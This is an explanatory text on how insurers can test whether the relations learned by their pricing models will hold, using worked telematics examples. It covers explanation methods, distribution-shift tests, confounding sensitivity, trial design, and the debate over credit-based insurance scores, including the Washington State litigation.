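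In a third test, 15 models predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records.

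None of these models priced insurance, so the study doesn't show how large the spread would be in a motor tariff. A GLM with 20 well-separated factors allows much less spread than a neural network, but the genetic result suggests that even a simple model can show it when columns overlap.

An explanation therefore describes only one trained model. If the insurer retrains in June, the relations it documented in January may have changed even if accuracy hasn't. Averaging several models doesn't establish which relations are correct. In the parking example, it produces something like Model C, which is another guess. However, a version of the kidney model without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary data. An insurer with several equally accurate models can likewise choose the one whose relations its experts can best defend, with little or no loss of accuracy.

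### What a customer may read into "40% impact"

The IAIS bases its sample text for customers on SHAP, a common method for calculating Shapley values. The text lists "driving history (40% impact)", vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The IAIS repeats in a footnote that such tools have technical limitations, but the sample text doesn't include what the 40% is a percentage of.

In the same format, Lena's letter would list a 57% impact for her age and 43% for her car. The 43% is a share of the €375 by which her premium exceeds the average, which comes to €162.50. She might read it as a share of her whole €900 premium, or about €390. Even if she reads it correctly, she may expect an ordinary car to save her €162.50, when it would save her €400.

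The percentages also depend on which drivers the insurer compares Lena with. If it compares her only with other drivers under 25, half of whom have powerful cars, her age contributes nothing and her car has a 100% impact, even though she and her premium are the same as before.

Percentages without a sign don't show whether a factor raised or lowered the price. Fernandes Machado and Huang give the Shapley values for a Florida house with a crawlspace, from a model that predicts flood damage as a share of insured value. The largest in magnitude, −0.041, is for the "no basement" column, and it lowers the prediction even though the house doesn't fit that description. The crawlspace column adds 0.018. They also applied LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of one customer. In that linear model, the crawlspace has by far the largest weight, +0.194. The two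 methods use different comparisons, so the results don't contradict each other, but a homeowner who received both could hardly tell whether the crawlspace was a problem.

Reading the letter as an account of why accidents happen is a more serious mistake, because a driving history partly reflects luck, traffic and decisions about which damage to report. A customer who learns that her driving history had a 40% impact may decide to pay for the next scratch herself instead of reporting it. Her history would stay clean and her premium low, even though the damage still happened.

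A more useful letter would say, "If you had an ordinary car and all your other details were the same, we would charge you €500 instead of €900." Lena can check this by asking for a quote, and the wording doesn't suggest that she would have fewer accidents in an ordinary car.

### Lower risk or only a lower premium?

Fernandes Machado and Huang's method produces statements of this kind. They fitted a Poisson GLM with nine factors to 98,058 synthetic motor telematics policies that imitate a Canadian programme. They treated three of the factors as changeable: rush-hour driving, extreme acceleration and extreme braking. One driver drove mostly in the evening rush hour and had both extreme acceleration and extreme braking on record. The model predicted a claim frequency of 22% for this driver, and the target was 20%.

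| Recommended change | New prediction | Upper bound at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% |
| No rush-hour driving, no extreme braking | 10% | 20% |
| Morning instead of evening rush hour, no extreme acceleration or braking | 7% | 18% |

All four meet the target according to the model. The study calls a recommendation reliable only if the upper bound also meets the target, which is true of only the last two. Across 1,000 test drivers and four search methods, 0.2% to 3.8% of recommendations met this standard.

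Reliable recommendations also had larger predicted reductions, 61% on average compared with 26%. Much of this difference probably follows from the method. The interval is centred on the prediction, so its upper end can be below the target only if the prediction is well below the target.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the word "reliable" suggests. It limits how often a random policyholder both has an accepted profile and exceeds the target, and at 80% confidence the limit is 20%. A driver's claims are whole numbers, so exceeding a target of 0.20 means having at least one claim. The 22% driver was at the 99.9th percentile of predictions, so far fewer than 20% of all drivers should have a claim. Any set of recommendations would then satisfy the guarantee, including useless ones. The study's filter is much stricter than the guarantee requires, but its strictness comes from the width of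 the intervals, not from evidence about what happens to a driver who changes.

Following the advice would lower this driver's premium as long as the insurer kept the model. Whether it would lower the risk depends on why these habits predict claims. Avoiding the rush hour plausibly prevents some accidents, since there are fewer cars on the road. Gentler braking may prevent fewer if the harsh braking was caused by city traffic that the driver still has to drive in. We can't tell from the data, because they don't include what happened to drivers who took the advice.

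If the driver follows the second recommendation and a claim costs €3,000, the pure premium falls from €660 to €360. If the true claim frequency falls only from 22% to 20%, the driver's expected claims still cost €600 a year, and the insurer loses an average of €240 a year.

Some of the advice in the flood results makes little physical sense. For one house without a basement, raising the building lowers the predicted loss from 46% of insured value to 38%. Raising it and adding a finished basement lowers the prediction to 21%, even though a finished basement gives floodwater more to damage. One possible reason is that houses with finished basements are insured for more, so the same damage is a smaller share of that value. This recommendation was among those chosen for their lower uncertainty, but filtering for uncertainty won't catch such a relation if the data contain plenty of examples of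 it. A flood engineer probably would, and finding relations that an expert can reject may be the best use of these tools.

Customers can also change what the insurer records without changing how they drive, for instance by leaving the device at home on difficult trips. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) adds a decision system designed to predict accurately both before and after people act on the advice.

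The alternative is costly for customers as well as insurers. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes how models lose accuracy when people game them, which forces their owners to rebuild them and makes earlier advice stop working. In the braking example, the insurer would retrain its model, find that gentle brakers now claim more often than before, and raise their price. The driver would have followed all the advice in the letter and still lost most of the discount. The paper reports, based on theory and experiments, that causal recommendations substantially reduce the incentive to game a model and improve its predictions. But to make such recommendations, the insurer has to know which habits cause claims, and it can't learn that from an explanation of its own model.

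## How to test whether an inferred relation will hold

Before an insurer uses its claims to test a relation in its model, it has to decide whether it wants to know if a factor causes the outcome or if the relation will hold under a particular change, such as a new sales channel. The answers can differ. A postcode doesn't cause accidents but may predict them for years. The payments that Bolderdijk and colleagues offered young drivers made them slow down, but the effect ended when the payments stopped.

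The insurer also has to specify which change in conditions the relation must withstand, because a relation that has held in every region and year can still fail in the first month of a new discount. An insurer that uses a factor only for pricing mainly needs to test for stability, but if it wants to reward or recommend something, it needs to test for causation too.

### Other years, regions and channels

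Insurers usually test a model on policies kept out of the training data. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) tests models on 100,000 of 500,000 Swiss motor policies, which it describes as the usual size for an 80:20 split. Testing on a random 20% can show that a model has memorised noise, but not that it relies on a relation that is about to change.

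A harder test uses policies that differ from the training data in a known way. The insurer trains the model on policies from 2022 to 2024 and tests it on those from 2025. It then leaves out each region and sales channel in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. When testing on the latest year, it has to allow for accidents that customers haven't reported yet, or the model will seem to predict too many claims.

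Newer models can lose their advantage in such a test. *A Posteriori Risk Classification and Ratemaking with Random Effects* (2022) compared how well several insurance models separate good risks from bad ones. On the test data, the more elaborate models did no better than the classical ones. According to the paper, a change in the claims of 2019 and the small number of claims may explain this, and models built only on historical data can't deal with a change that has no precedent.

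Accuracy can fall because the new customers are harder to predict, even if the relation hasn't changed. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) separates these two causes by training one model on the earlier year and one on the later year, then testing both on held-out data from the later year. Both models do badly if the later year is just harder to predict, but if the newer model does significantly better, the older one is out of date.

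Ji and colleagues applied the test to US health insurance claims from 2015 to 2020, covering more than 1.6 million patients and 242 outcomes, such as a diabetes diagnosis. Among 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, they found a shift across the whole population in 9.7%, but a shift in at least some group of patients in 93.0%. So a portfolio-wide average can hide shifts within groups. But an insurer couldn't act on all of these shifts, because the algorithm searches for patients on whom the old model does worse and may use the outcome itself to define the group. Their example is people aged 45 to 50 who are diagnosed with cancer after the starting age for screening drops from 50 to 45, and nobody can say in advance who those people will be.

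The benchmark by Gardner and colleagues can't show how common drops in accuracy are, because it includes only tasks where the drop was statistically significant.

If a model passes these tests, its relations held under the changes that occurred in the data. The telematics model would pass as long as drivers kept choosing for themselves whether to use the device, just as it passed on randomly chosen policies.

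### Comparing the coefficients

A model can predict well in a new region even if one of its relations is wrong there, because errors in other factors may offset the mistake. The insurer can check for such a relation by fitting the model separately in each environment and comparing the coefficients.

Suppose the telematics insurer sold its first 10,000 policies through agents and has another 10,000 customers from a website. Half of the website customers are careful drivers. The website adds the device to every order unless the customer removes it, so 85% of the careful drivers and 75% of the others get one.

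| | Agents | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with device | 300 of 4,000 (7.5%) | 775 of 8,000 (9.7%) |
| Claims without device | 700 of 6,000 (11.7%) | 225 of 2,000 (11.3%) |
| Multiplier for the device | 0.64 | 0.86 |

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the insurer compares the logarithms of the two multipliers and divides by the standard error, which for claim counts is approximately:

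z = (ln 0.86 − ln 0.64) / √(1/300 + 1/700 + 1/775 + 1/225) = 0.29 / 0.10 ≈ 2.9

Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The device is the same in both channels, so the most likely explanation is that different kinds of people have it in each.

Even if the multipliers had matched, customers might have selected themselves in the same way in both channels. The comparison can also raise false alarms. With 30 factors tested at the usual 5% level, an average of 1.5 will differ significantly by chance. When two factors nearly always occur together, such as city living and street parking, their coefficients can change a lot between fits even though nobody's risk has changed.

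### Changed customers or a changed relation?

When accuracy falls, the insurer needs to know how much of the fall comes from a different mix of customers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, answer this by looking at the kinds of customers that are common both before and after the change. They train a second model to guess from the inputs alone whether a record is old or new, and give the most weight to the records it finds hard to place. If a type of customer has share p before and q after, its weight in this shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q). The rise in error then has three parts:

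rise = (shared, old relation − old customers) + (shared, new relation − shared, old relation) + (new customers − shared, new relation)

The middle part comes from the changed relation and the other two from the changed mix. Here is an invented example, in which a higher score means worse predictions:

| | Share before | Share after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 24 |
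| 25 or older | 80% | 50% | 10 | 12 |

The average error rises from 12 to 18. In the shared population, 32% of drivers are under 25, and the error rises from 13.2 to 15.8. So the changed relation accounts for 2.6 of the 6 points of added error, and the changed mix of drivers accounts for the other 3.4.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split, which changes the mix first and then the relation, and this gives a different answer. With the new mix and the old relation, the error would be 15, so each change accounts for 3 points. Neither answer is wrong, so the insurer should choose its method before it sees the results. The paper's method also looks for subgroups with large losses, after an expert has set the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth investigating.

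A changed relation in this sense only means that the outcome has changed for the same recorded inputs. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict who was employed. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. But they had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any new records from Maryland.

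*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar diagnosis for credit scorecards. It tests whether the portfolio's composition, and then covariate shift, can explain the deterioration in KS, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself. The Maryland example shows that this remainder may include the effect of a missing variable.

The split also needs the same kinds of customers in both periods. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined where the two populations don't overlap. For example, an insurer that had no drivers under 25 last year can't tell whether their risk has changed.

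Testing whether an inferred relation still holds needs recent claims as well as customer data, because customer data alone may not show that the relation has changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tables, scrambled the outcomes in its test data and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but a detector that used only the inputs generally stayed at its baseline. The one visible exception was a dataset in which the researchers' sampling had inadvertently changed the inputs slightly.

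An insurer can simulate applying a causal model, such as an estimate of how customers respond to price, to a new population. *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans, 2024) describes a procedure that estimates how outcomes depend on the other variables in the new population, then uses that relation to generate artificial outcomes for the old one. The procedure trains the causal model on these outcomes and tests whether the model recovers the effect in the new population. Because both populations share the same relation by design, passing the test shows only that the model can handle a different mix of customers.

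### What it would cost if the relation failed

The insurer can calculate what a change would cost before it happens, even though past data can't include it. The usual measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Suppose the telematics insurer aims for a loss ratio of 70% and loses money above 75%. If it fits the device to everyone and bases its price on the €300 pure premium, each driver pays €300 / 0.7, or about €429.

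The 4,000 drivers who already have a device will still file 300 claims. The other 6,000 now file 700. With the device, they would file 450 if it caused the whole gap in claim rates between the groups, and 575 if it caused only half.

| Share of the gap caused by the device | Total claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 750 | 70% |
| 64% | 840 | 78% |
| 50% | 875 | 82% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 93% |

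The plan breaks even only if the device causes at least 79% of the gap. Jin and Vasserman estimated 64% for real volunteers, so even the best available evidence for such a programme wouldn't support this price.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), on consumer surveys that language models answer in place of people, describes a more general version of the test. This version sets a limit, Γ, on how far the outcome for any type of person may move, and checks whether the conclusion still holds in the worst case within that limit. The insurer's plan at least breaks even in the worst case if Γ is no more than about 0.9 percentage points, because its break-even point is a claim frequency of 8.4% among new device users instead of 7.5%.

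The paper suggests using the measured change in the inputs as a guide to the largest plausible Γ, since relations typically change less than inputs do. An insurer shouldn't rely on this, because garages can raise their rates by 30% while the insurer's customers stay the same. If the plan passes a stress test, the insurer knows it can afford the failure it tested, but not how likely that failure is.

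### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

None of the tests so far establishes whether the device prevents claims. The cheapest test of that is a calculation from VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It starts with the risk ratio RR, here 11.7% / 7.5% = 1.56:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.56 + √(1.56 × 0.56) ≈ 2.5

After adjustment for the recorded factors, a hidden confounder could explain the whole gap if it were associated with both the device and claims by risk ratios of at least 2.5 each (the E-value). If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The lower limit of the risk ratio's 95% confidence interval is 1.37, which gives an E-value of about 2.1. VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting both E-values.

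The confounder in this example is known, so we can check the method. The largest factor by which a confounder can inflate a risk ratio is:

B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

RR_UD measures how strongly the confounder predicts claims. It is 3, because careless drivers have a 15% claim frequency and careful ones 5%. RR_EU measures how unevenly the confounder is spread. It is 2.67, because careless drivers make up 67% of those without a device and 25% of those with one. B is therefore 8 / 4.67, or 1.71. That is more than 1.56, so carefulness is strong enough to explain the whole gap.

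Whether an E-value of 2.5 is reassuring depends on which confounders are plausible. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, decline to give cut-offs. They recommend naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured factors. They concede that if several important confounders are missing, even a large E-value is weak evidence and the data probably can't answer the question. A motor insurer without data on carefulness, mileage or traffic may well be in that position.

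Critics object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about any actual confounder. The earlier example supports this objection. Adjusting for a clean licence lowers the risk ratio from 1.56 to 1.35 and the E-value from 2.5 to 2.0, so the better analysis looks less robust.

People may also use the E-value to reassure themselves. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers with 516 E-values, and only 14 of the papers acknowledged that confounding probably threatened their conclusions. But VanderWeele and Mathur point out that 52 of 69 other papers from the same journals didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. The E-value is useful for opening a debate about a specific confounder, but the insurer shouldn't use it to settle the matter.

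The E-value formula needs a risk ratio, but a logistic regression, which insurers often use to predict which customers will leave, gives an odds ratio. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, the odds ratio can be used directly if the outcome affects fewer than 15% of people; otherwise, one should use its square root. VanderWeele and Ding warn that confounding is only one source of bias, so a large E-value doesn't rule out bias from, for example, drivers not reporting small accidents.

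### Outcomes that the device can't affect

A negative control is an outcome that the factor can't influence but a suspected confounder can. Suppose the telematics customers also insure their homes with the company, and careful people cause accidental damage at home in 2% of years and other people in 6%. The home claim frequency will then be 3% for customers with the device in their car and 4.7% for customers without it. The device can't prevent accidental damage at home, so the gap must reflect who chose the device.

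An even simpler negative control is the claims record from before the device was available. In the example, the drivers who later chose the device already had a claim frequency of 7.5%, compared with 11.7% for the others.

If a negative control shows no gap, the insurer has found no sign of confounders that affect the control outcome, but there may be others. City traffic, for example, causes motor claims but not home claims for spilled paint, so comparing home claims would not reveal its effect. A small sample can also hide a real gap. If only a tenth of the customers had a home policy, the insurer would expect 12 home claims in one group and 28 in the other, and noise could easily hide the difference in rates.

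Earlier motor claims can also mislead, since some drivers may take the device because a recent accident has raised their premium. Their claims will probably fall back to their usual level the next year even if the device has no effect.

### Accidents of history

Sometimes an event unrelated to risk determines who gets the factor, which economists call a natural experiment. At the Danish insurers, for example, workload partly determined which customers received help.

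Suppose 3,000 customers order a telematics device, and a strike delays delivery to half of them by six months. All of them wanted the device, so the insurer can compare the two halves during the delay without the bias of comparing volunteers with people who declined. It should first check that the halves were similar in age, region and earlier claims. If the strike affected only the warehouse that serves the cities, traffic would again confound the comparison.

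Such an opportunity rarely provides enough data. At 7.5 claims per 100 drivers a year, each half of the volunteers would file about 56 claims in six months, and the insurer would usually fail to detect a 25% reduction in claims. Even a clear result would apply only to volunteers.

Fixed rules can also create natural experiments. If the insurer requires the device for drivers under 25, it can compare drivers just under and just over that age. But many tariffs also change at 25, which may alter how much a claim costs the driver and therefore how many accidents drivers report. The insurer would have to find out what else changes at 25, and it would still learn only about drivers of about that age.

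### How large a trial has to be

To plan a randomised trial of the device, the insurer first has to say how large an effect it wants to detect. The average claim frequency is 10%, and the €300 premium requires it to fall to 7.5%. The number of policy years needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0694) / 0.000625 ≈ 2,000

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula is based on whether a driver has any claim in a given year. If the insurer instead counts every claim, it needs about 2,200 policy years in each group.

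Smaller effects need far larger trials. The advanced driving course reduced claims from 8 per 100 drivers to 7.5, and detecting that would take about 45,000 policy years in each group. Refusals also increase the size needed. If only half of the customers offered a device accept it, an effect of 2.5 points shrinks to 1.25 across everyone offered it, and the trial needs about 8,500 policy years in each group. The insurer still has to compare everyone it made the offer to with everyone it didn't, because dropping the people who refused would mean comparing volunteers with everybody again.

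Randomising prices is harder to justify than randomising devices. In Britain, the FCA's cap on home and motor renewal prices also applies to trials. Where insurers have to file their tariffs and apply them equally, random prices may be illegal. The expert group convened by EIOPA wants insurers to understand and clearly explain why seemingly similar risks have different prices. It also advises against price optimisation that aims to charge customers as much as they are willing to pay, and a price trial can supply the data needed for that.

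Randomizing who gets cover raises more serious problems. Where the law requires drivers to have liability insurance, an insurer can't leave a control group uninsured. Even where cover is voluntary, someone assigned to the group without it could lose a house and have no insurance to cover the loss.

An insurer can often avoid these problems by giving everybody the device eventually and randomising who gets it first, or by keeping the price the same in both groups. If it has to vary prices, it could offer random discounts, so nobody pays more because of the trial. Customers should still know about the trial and be able to refuse a device that records where they drive.

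### When independent models agree

EIOPA's expert group suggests a much cheaper test. It says one can consider a model robust if its output is similar to that of other, independent models, and recommends running models in parallel. (The report gives the group's views, which aren't necessarily EIOPA's.)

For the telematics discount, this test would give the wrong answer. If the insurer fits a GLM, boosted trees and a neural network to predict claims from whether a driver has the device, all three will predict a claim rate of about 7.5% with the device and 11.7% without it. All three will be wrong by 2.5 percentage points when every driver gets a device.

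The reason is simple. Let b be the error that comes from the shared data and e₁ and e₂ the errors specific to each model:

error of model 1 − error of model 2 = (b + e₁) − (b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

An error that all the models share cancels out when the insurer compares them, so adding more models with the same error won't reveal it. The group's other criterion, that a model's parameters shouldn't change much when its training data change, has the same weakness if every subset of the data comes from the same confounded records.

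Using very different types of model doesn't help much either. In Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy on familiar data and the change in the share of positive outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data, so knowing a model's type adds little once you know its accuracy on familiar data.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. It can reveal a programming mistake, an overfitted model or an input for which the data don't determine the answer. The insurer should compare its models on unusual customers as well as typical ones, because models can differ mainly on unusual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did.

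Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when their likely errors differ. Pearce (2023) argues in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* that causal conclusions usually draw on many study designs and populations, not on one ideal study. If the delayed deliveries, the drivers just under 25 and a small trial all showed a similar effect, a single confounder would be unlikely to explain all three results. A second insurer's data would add less if its customers had also chosen whether to use the device.

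### A test plan for the telematics discount

Before fitting the device to every car, the invented insurer could write down the following plan. The thresholds are examples, and another insurer might reasonably choose different ones.

| Test | Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Device multiplier in 2023 and 2024, then in 2024 and 2025 | Each pair differs by less than 2.5 standard errors | Pass |
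| Device multiplier for agents and website | Differs by less than 2.5 standard errors | Fail (2.9) |
| Claims before the device, later users and others | Differ by less than 2.5 standard errors | Fail (7.1) |
| Device causes only half of the gap | Loss ratio no higher than 75% | Fail (82%) |
| Trial with 2,000 new customers in each group for a year | Cut in pure premium no larger than the lower end of the 95% interval for the effect × €4,000 | No cut expected |

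The limit is set at 2.5 standard errors because the first three rows contain four comparisons. Each has a 1.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than 5%. The insurer should also treat a comparison as not done if either group has too few claims, say fewer than 200. Otherwise a relation could pass simply because there is little data.

After the two failures, the insurer can keep the voluntary discount as a price for the people who choose it, as long as they keep choosing it for similar reasons. But it shouldn't treat the gap as an effect of the device, and it needs the trial before making the device standard.

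The insurer should analyse the trial only once, at the end. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) shows by simulation that checking a sound model ten times at the 5% level, and acting on the first alarm, raises the chance of a false alarm to 21%. Ten planned checks at 0.5% each brought it down to 3%. The same applies to monitoring after a launch, so the insurer should fix the number of checks for the year and divide the 5% among them.

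The rule for the trial is deliberately strict. Suppose the device works and claim frequency falls from 10% to 7.5%. With 2,000 customers in each group, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 0.75 to 4.25 percentage points. The insurer could then cut the pure premium by €30 (0.75% of €4,000) instead of the planned €100. With about 24,500 customers in each group, the insurer could cut it by €80 after the same result. If the device does nothing, the insurer has about a 2.5% chance of approving any cut, and the cut would usually be small.

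## Whether a rating factor must be a cause of claims

An insurer can randomly assign telematics devices to drivers, but not age, address or credit history. If it had to prove that every rating factor causes claims, it would have to drop much of its tariff. Actuaries hold that a factor only needs to be related to expected cost. Critics want a causal relation, or at least a plausible explanation of why the factor matters, both for fairness and because they expect unexplained correlations to stop holding sooner.

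### What the US actuarial standard requires

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005), which is in force, guides actuaries who sort customers into risk classes. Under section 3.2.1, they should select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes, and they can demonstrate the relation by showing a correlation in actual or reasonably anticipated experience. Section 3.2.2 adds that "it is not necessary for the actuary to establish a cause and effect relationship".

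Besides correlating with claims, a characteristic should rest on facts that others can readily verify and that customers can't easily manipulate. Actuaries may sometimes skip demonstrating the correlation, for example with drivers whose eyesight is seriously impaired and uncorrected, because everyone knows how bad eyesight leads to accidents. Under the standard, a causal argument can therefore replace a demonstrated correlation, although actuaries never have to make one.

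The Board has proposed a revision, *Risk Classification*, and took comments on it until 1 May 2024. Actuaries still wouldn't have to demonstrate causation, but they would need a "rational explanation" that the relation is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". US regulators asked for something similar in their comment on the IAIS draft. The Board still had a task force working on the revision in 2025, according to the *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and it lists the proposal under *Ongoing Exposure Drafts*, so the 2005 text still applies.

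### The case for pricing on correlations

The actuarial argument starts from the premise that a fair premium is an accurate estimate of what a customer will cost. The Casualty Actuarial Society adopted a principle of this kind in 1988, which Côté, Côté and Charpentier quote in *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Any characteristic that predicts cost beyond what the other factors already explain will improve the estimate, whatever the reason it predicts cost. An insurer that ignores it also risks adverse selection, in which low-risk customers find cheaper cover elsewhere and high-risk customers stay. The Actuarial Standards Board gives the example of nineteenth-century assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that disregarded age.

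NAMIC, an association of US mutual insurers, makes a legal argument as well: state rating laws require correlation, not causality.

Someone who thinks fairness involves more than accuracy can reject the starting premise. The claim about accuracy also holds only in conditions like those in the data, as the insurer found when it fitted the telematics device to every car. The danger of adverse selection depends on what competitors are allowed to do. If the law bars all insurers from using a factor, none can use it to attract another's low-risk customers. Those customers may still buy less cover or none, but drivers who need liability insurance by law don't have that choice.

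### The fairness and stability arguments

The fairness argument for requiring rating factors to cause claims is that customers should pay for their own risk. A factor that doesn't cause claims makes some customers pay more because they statistically resemble people who bring more risk.

Causal factors also make some people pay for other people's claims. Inexperience probably causes accidents, but a careful 19-year-old still pays for the careless ones. Causation also differs from responsibility, since an inherited illness can cause medical claims although nobody chose it. The argument that rating factors must be causes therefore needs a further premise about what people can control or deserve to pay for, and people who agree about causes can disagree about that.

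The argument that a rating factor must be a cause of claims is more convincing in a narrower form. If a factor doesn't cause claims, a customer can spend money changing it without preventing any accidents, or pay more for years because of something she can't change by driving better.

The stability argument holds that premiums based on causes will stay adequate for longer, but the benchmarks described earlier give this little general support. An insurer with annual contracts can also adjust its prices when a correlation fades. The argument is strongest for factors that customers can easily change, and the Board's condition about manipulation already covers some of these factors without mentioning causes.

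A compromise is to require a rational explanation for using a rating factor. In ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers Dispute FTC Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), consumer groups warn that insurers could price on hair colour if they didn't have to show a meaningful connection. The 2005 standard more or less allows this, provided that hair colour correlates with claims and customers don't dye their hair to get a lower premium.

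However, testing factors again on fresh data probably protects against coincidences better than asking for explanations, because people can explain almost anything. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 candidate factors, of which only 20 are related to claims. At the 5% significance level and with 80% power, it will find about 16 of the real relations and 49 coincidences. If it tests these 65 again on fresh data, about 13 real relations and 2 coincidences will remain.

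An insurer that knows why a rating factor predicts claims can work out what could break the correlation, which it can't do from the correlation alone. If a postcode predicts claims because of traffic, the insurer should watch for new roads. If it predicts claims because garages there are expensive, the insurer should watch for new garages instead.

### Credit history as the hard case

Many US insurers use credit-based insurance scores to set prices, although the typical inputs to these scores don't describe how people drive. In testimony, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, listed those inputs as late payments and bankruptcies, how close people are to their credit limits, applications for new credit, the length of the credit history and the types of credit used.

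The Federal Trade Commission (2007) nevertheless found that the scores are effective predictors of car insurance claims. According to Truth on the Market's *The FTC releases its credit-based insurance scores report* (2007), they predict the number of claims and their total cost, among other things. The Commission also found that African-Americans and Hispanics tend to have lower scores than non-Hispanic whites and Asians, so they likely pay relatively more when insurers use the scores.

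Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice objected that the agency had found no explanation for the connection. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that other factors might explain the correlation and that scores could be proxies for race or income. The scores would still predict claims in that case, so the objection matters mainly for whether the price is fair and how long the correlation will last.

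At least three mechanisms could produce the correlation, and each would leave different traces in the claims:

- People who are careful with money may also be careful at the wheel. The score should then predict both liability claims and damage to the customer's own car.
- People short of cash may claim for small losses that others pay for themselves. The score should then predict small claims for the customer's own car much better than injuries to other people.
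- Scores may reflect where people live and how much traffic they face. The correlation should then shrink when the insurer compares drivers with similar addresses and mileage.

More than one may be true, and a recession would affect them differently.

Recessions and relief measures can also change what a credit file records. Suppose 20% of an insurer's customers have a late payment on file and a 12% claim frequency, while the other 80% have clean files and a 7% frequency. Lenders then allow some borrowers to postpone payments, and the lenders report those accounts as up to date. If this clears the files of half the late payers and everyone drives as before, the claim frequency among customers with clean files rises to (80 × 7 + 10 × 12) / 90, or about 7.6%, and the insurer now charges these customers too little.

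Job losses have the opposite effect. If a tenth of all customers lose their jobs, fall behind on payments for the first time and keep driving as before, the claim frequency among customers with a late payment falls to (20 × 12 + 10 × 7) / 30, or 10.3%. An insurer that still charges them for 12% overcharges them. In both cases, late payers still claim more than others, but the old prices are wrong.

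### Washington State's attempt to bar credit scores

Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule on 23 March 2021 that temporarily banned insurance credit scoring. A month later, Judge Mary Sue Wilson refused the industry's request to suspend it, finding that Kreidler had shown good cause for the emergency rule and hadn't exceeded his authority (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2021). But on 8 October she invalidated the rule, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Court overturns Washington's credit ban in insurance quoting* (2021). In *Kreidler considers options after court ruling credit scoring emergency rule*, the commissioner's office called the ruling narrow.

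Kreidler adopted another temporary ban in February 2022. It covered car, homeowner and renter insurance and was due to take effect on 4 March, but Carrier Management (2022) reports that it remained on hold during the litigation.

He said the 2022 rule would protect policyholders whose finances had suffered in the pandemic, which resembles the example of the job losses. But he also had objections to credit scoring that did not depend on the pandemic. He had called it "unjust, secretive and unrealistic" and wanted insurers to use more reliable and fairer factors.

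The insurers replied that the rule was arbitrary and that the commissioner had no authority to make it. Their side also relied on the professional standard's place in US practice, and in November 2021 the actuarial consultancy Milliman (2021) submitted Standard No. 12 for the rulemaking record. Mark Mullet, who chaired the state senate committee responsible for insurance, objected to higher premiums for people with strong credit histories in a statement published by the Washington Senate Democrats. Barring a predictive factor does raise premiums for the customers it rated as lower risk, because insurers have to recover the same claims costs from the same customers without it.

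On 29 July 2022, Judge Indu Thomas ruled that Commissioner Kreidler had exceeded his statutory authority, though she found that the rule wasn't "arbitrary and capricious" (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2022). She also said the record contained credible information that the use of credit scores is discriminatory (Insurance Journal, 2022). On 29 August, the commissioner's office said that a specific state statute dealt with credit scoring and that Kreidler would not appeal.

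The outcome doesn't settle whether the relation between credit scores and claims still held. The insurers won because of the limits of the commissioner's powers, not because a court found that scores still predicted claims. Finding that a rule isn't arbitrary also doesn't establish that scores had stopped doing so.

Insurers could answer the question from their own files by comparing the claim frequencies of customers with and without late payments, before and after the change. The ratio of the two frequencies is a better measure than the frequencies themselves, because lighter traffic during a lockdown would reduce claims in both groups. In the job-loss example, the ratio falls from 12/7, or 1.71, to 10.3/7, or 1.48. An insurer would have an 80% chance of detecting this drop with about 40,000 policy years from each period.

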